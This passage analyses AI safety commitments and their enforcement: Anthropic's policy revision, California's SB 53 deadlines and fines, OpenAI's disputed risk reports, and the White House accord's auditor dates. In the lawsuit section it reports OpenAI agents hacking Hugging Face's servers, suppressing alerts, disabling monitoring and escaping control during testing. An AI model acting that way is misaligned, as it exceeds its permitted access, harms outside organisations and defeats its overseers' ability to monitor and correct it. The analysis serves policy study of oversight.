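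The February 2026 revision has features of both. Anthropic acted before it had reached the higher thresholds, explained its reasons at length and took on reporting duties that outsiders can check. It was not avoiding the nearest threshold, which covered models able to do the work of a junior researcher. Two weeks earlier it had said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult, but crossing the threshold would have required little more of the company, which already had the necessary security and was already publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models. The next thresholds were more demanding because they called for protection against theft by states, and Karnofsky wrote that company leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching them within two years. The revision improved on much of the old policy's transparency, but it weakened the duty to stop, which can now lapse if a single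 rival is careless.

The timing of a revision can mislead, because people often discover that a rule is unworkable only when they try to apply it. A company that wants to show good faith could publish its revision as a draft and keep the old rule for models already in training. This should cause little difficulty if the old rule is merely badly written. If the company cannot accept applying the old rule to even one more model, outsiders learn that the rule was about to restrict what it could do.

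## Deadlines under California law and the White House accord

Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it, with a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. A watchdog accuses OpenAI of releasing three models without the risk ratings its own framework promised, but there is no public sign that the state has fined anyone under the law. OpenAI and five other companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors and take other safety steps by the end of January 2027. That agreement has no stated penalty, and a company can meet most of its dates by starting a task rather than finishing it.

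### What California's law requires

The law, usually called SB 53, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires each of these large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evading human control.

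A framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors and the risks of using a model inside the company. The company decides what to promise on each, so it can choose a high threshold or a weak safeguard and still comply, as long as it describes its approach and follows it.

| Duty of a large developer | When it is due |
|---|---|
| Publish a framework | From 1 January 2026 |
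| Review the framework | At least once a year |
| Publish a material change to the framework, with reasons | Within 30 days |
| Publish a report on a new or substantially modified model, including the results of risk assessments | At or before release |
| Send the state a summary of risks from using models internally | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses |
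| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

Anyone can see when a company releases a model, so outsiders can easily check whether the report due at release is late. Under SB 53, making a model available for others to use counts as deployment unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. This definition makes it harder to argue, as Google did in 2025, that an experimental release does not yet need a published safety report.

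xAI may already have missed the 30-day deadline. Its framework of June 2026 dropped both numerical limits in the previous version, which had cited California's law, and gave no reason. If that was a material change, xAI had to publish a justification by the end of July, though it may have published one separately.

Only the attorney general can sue for the fine, and the amount depends on how serious the violation is. The law sets no minimum fine and has no procedure for giving a late company an extension. Earlier drafts were stricter. A bill analysis from the California Legislature lists amendments that cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), one version would have required yearly independent audits from 2030.

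*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), describes SB 53's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies verify their claims. Without the audits, verification is the weaker part, because the state receives incident reports and confidential summaries but no independent body has to check whether a company followed its framework. The law has nonetheless already inspired similar rules in New York and Illinois.

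### Why Anthropic wrote a second framework

In December 2025, about two weeks before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and rates a model's capability in each area by tier. Anthropic said the framework would satisfy SB 53 and other regulations. It said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and set out what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from the law.

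A sensible reason for the split is that a company may promise less if its whole safety policy is legally binding. If SB 53 had applied to the voluntary policy in 2024, Anthropic's three-day delay in finishing tests could have counted as a violation, and the company might have been less willing to disclose it.

Anthropic's most detailed promises are in the document that California cannot enforce. Gallagher objects that the legal framework defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. This makes the framework easy to comply with, so an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had complied.

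Anthropic also wrote that SB 53 ensures that companies cannot abandon such commitments "quietly". Less than ten weeks later, it openly revised its voluntary policy to drop its promise to pause. If that policy had been its legal framework, SB 53 would have required Anthropic to publish the new version with its reasons, which it did, but not to keep the promise.

### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

OpenAI published a legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the framework commits the company to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each risk, OpenAI is supposed to give the model a tier from one to three, which determines the safeguards.

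In September 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and none of the safety reports gave a tier for any of the four risks. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, pointed out that SB 53 lets companies choose their own rules but then requires them to follow those rules.

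OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document describes how its practices correspond to regulatory requirements. Under the older framework, OpenAI had rated Astra "Critical" for cyberattacks, the highest level, so it had not played down that risk.

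This answer is fair for cyberattacks, where readers can find an equivalent rating, but poor for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers internally, but that would probably not be enough, because SB 53 requires the report published with a new model to summarise the assessments made under the company's legal framework, and their results.

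Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) covers an earlier accusation under the same law, over the release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February. That dispute depended on whether the wording of OpenAI's policy was ambiguous. The September allegation is easier to judge because anyone can check whether the tiers are in the safety reports.

### A lawsuit under different laws

California has sued OpenAI over its July cyberattack on Hugging Face, not over the missing tiers. According to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August, before the suit, and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. He was also monitoring whether the wider industry was complying with state law.

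Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, and neither its title page nor its introduction mentions SB 53.

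One reason may be that the attack fell outside SB 53's reporting rules. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state did not think the attack met the threshold. An incident has to cause death, injury or harm on the law's catastrophic scale, or involve a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Breaking into another company's servers does not meet that threshold by itself. OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. That may come closer, but only if the agents used deception and made a catastrophe materially more likely.

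The complaint alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public material, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified, and that the company has published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

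The suit could affect voluntary promises too. Bonta argues that OpenAI's public assurances about monitoring and secure testing misled its customers and the public. If a court agrees, a company that breaks a safety promise could be liable even if no AI law required the promise.

### How large is the maximum fine?

Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports quarterly revenue of $17 billion, which is about $185 million a day, or $1 million every eight minutes. Even the $10 million maximum in the earlier draft would have been less than an hour and a half of revenue. OpenAI is also very large, and Gallagher cites a valuation of $730 billion from earlier in 2026.

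The law does not specify how to count violations. If a court found against OpenAI, the maximum penalty would be $3 million if it counted each of the three releases once, or $12 million if it counted each of the twelve missing tiers. The EU's maximum penalty, 3 percent of worldwide turnover, would be about $2 billion for a company with annual revenue at Anthropic's current rate.

The low maximum fine matters more for some duties than for others. Once a company has assessed a model, adding four ratings to a safety report takes almost no work, so a small fine and some embarrassment may be enough to make the company do it. A small fine is less likely to make a company delay a release until a safeguard works. In the earlier illustration of credibility, delaying a safeguard was worth $10 million to a company, and a $1 million fine would not change its decision even if it were certain to be caught.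 Delaying a safeguard could be worth far more to a real company of this size.

An official finding might also hurt a company beyond the fine. Customers, insurers and investors may take a court's judgment more seriously than a watchdog's. No court has made such a finding yet, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### Proposals to strengthen the law

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, which it had opposed, to models still in training or evaluation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wants developers to monitor these models for serious incidents, meaning conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wants stronger protection against models that get around a company's internal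 security.

OpenAI's definition would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. OpenAI made the request a month after disclosing that attack, when the law was already likely to change, so the company had a reason to help shape the change. The proposal would still close a gap in the law, and it would also apply to OpenAI's competitors.

Governor Gavin Newsom went much further on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations under which the state, rather than each company, would set baseline standards. Companies would need independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and a verified way to shut a model down. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human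 input.

These powers would fill the largest gaps in SB 53, but they are only recommendations. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so the next governor will decide whether to pursue them. Newsom has already signed two laws that prepare for outside checks. SB 813 sets up a system of independent organisations to assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

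Gallagher cites Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI. Ball sees the flexibility the law gives companies as arguably a strength, because AI changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Gallagher wants an independent body to write the standards, and points to a proposal by Gillian Hadfield, who advised on Newsom's recommendations, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Under their proposal, government would choose the outcomes, and licensed private bodies would compete to develop ways of achieving them.

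SB 53 also sets deadlines for the state. From 1 January 2027, the emergency services office must report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must report on disclosures from whistleblowers. By the same date, the technology department must recommend whether to change the definitions of the models and companies covered. The incident report will combine cases and leave out names, so it may show how many incidents companies reported without showing which company was late.

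SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pre-empt state AI laws. According to Gallagher, the White House proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks to replace them.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. All but SpaceX had joined the Seoul commitments, as had xAI, which SpaceX owns. Microsoft and Amazon had also joined the Seoul commitments but are not among the accord's six signatories.

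The accord contained four commitments but no dates. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, sets out the dates that the White House announced on 3 December after a meeting with the companies:

| Date | Commitment | Enough to meet the date |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | A team exists |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | A signed contract |
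| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | A published plan |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Standards that the company has adopted |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check whether the company is keeping to the accord | A serious attempt to hold the meeting |

The three December dates require companies only to begin. No date requires the auditor to finish, and the controls will be due on the dates in each company's roadmap. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the controls should ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Such unexpected access was the problem behind the summer's incidents.

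Companies must do more to meet the January date for internal standards, since the standards have to be in place by then. But each company sets its own standards and could set them low. The companies promised only that they "will aim" to hold the board meeting by 31 January, so a company could miss that date without breaking its promise.

Dates for starting work can still be useful. A company that has not hired an auditor by the end of December will be visibly late within four weeks of accepting the deadline, whereas American railroads had years before their first deadline. A plan may also be the right first step if nobody knows how long the controls will take to build. But a company could meet every date and then do little, because there is no later deadline for results. Four weeks is also a short time to choose a good auditor.

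#### Who will check

The accord relies partly on the companies to check themselves, through auditors they hire and committees of their boards. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force starts work* that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the accord. The announced schedule does not require anyone to publish the auditors' findings.

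The pledges are voluntary and have no stated penalty. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", while Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls it "nonbinding" but says the December meeting gave it more weight. The task force told companies in October that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". That warning was about reporting and correcting incidents. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting that week.

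The White House is better placed to follow up than the governments behind the Seoul commitments were, because it has a named task force in charge and is dealing with only six companies. The task force's charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI. That period ends on 12 February 2027, twelve days after the last of the companies' deadlines, which makes it a natural time for officials to publish a record of who met them.

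A company could make its accord promises enforceable by writing them into its framework under SB 53. If it promised in the framework to use an outside auditor and then failed to do so, California could seek a fine. But companies have little reason to do this, and Anthropic's separate frameworks suggest that at least one company prefers to keep its legal duties narrow.

### Leverage outside the law and the accord

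The federal government has already shown that it can cost a company much more than a $1 million fine. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the administration's executive order that month disclaimed any licensing requirement.

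If the two models would have brought in 5 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its later rate of $185 million a day, losing them for 19 days would have cost about $175 million, or 175 times California's maximum fine for one violation. The actual loss may have been smaller, since some customers would have used Anthropic's older models instead.

No official appears to have publicly tied this power to the accord's dates. Companies may still take it into account, because the government asking them to hire an auditor could also block their next release. That could make them more punctual than one would expect from the accord's text alone.

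But the government's June action against Anthropic came months before the accord existed, so it does not show how the government would treat a late auditor or an unfinished roadmap. Withdrawing a major model over a missing contract would also be disproportionate and hurt customers who had nothing to do with the delay. Companies may reasonably expect the government to reserve that step for a more serious problem. If so, the possibility of withdrawal adds little to the credibility of the December and January dates.
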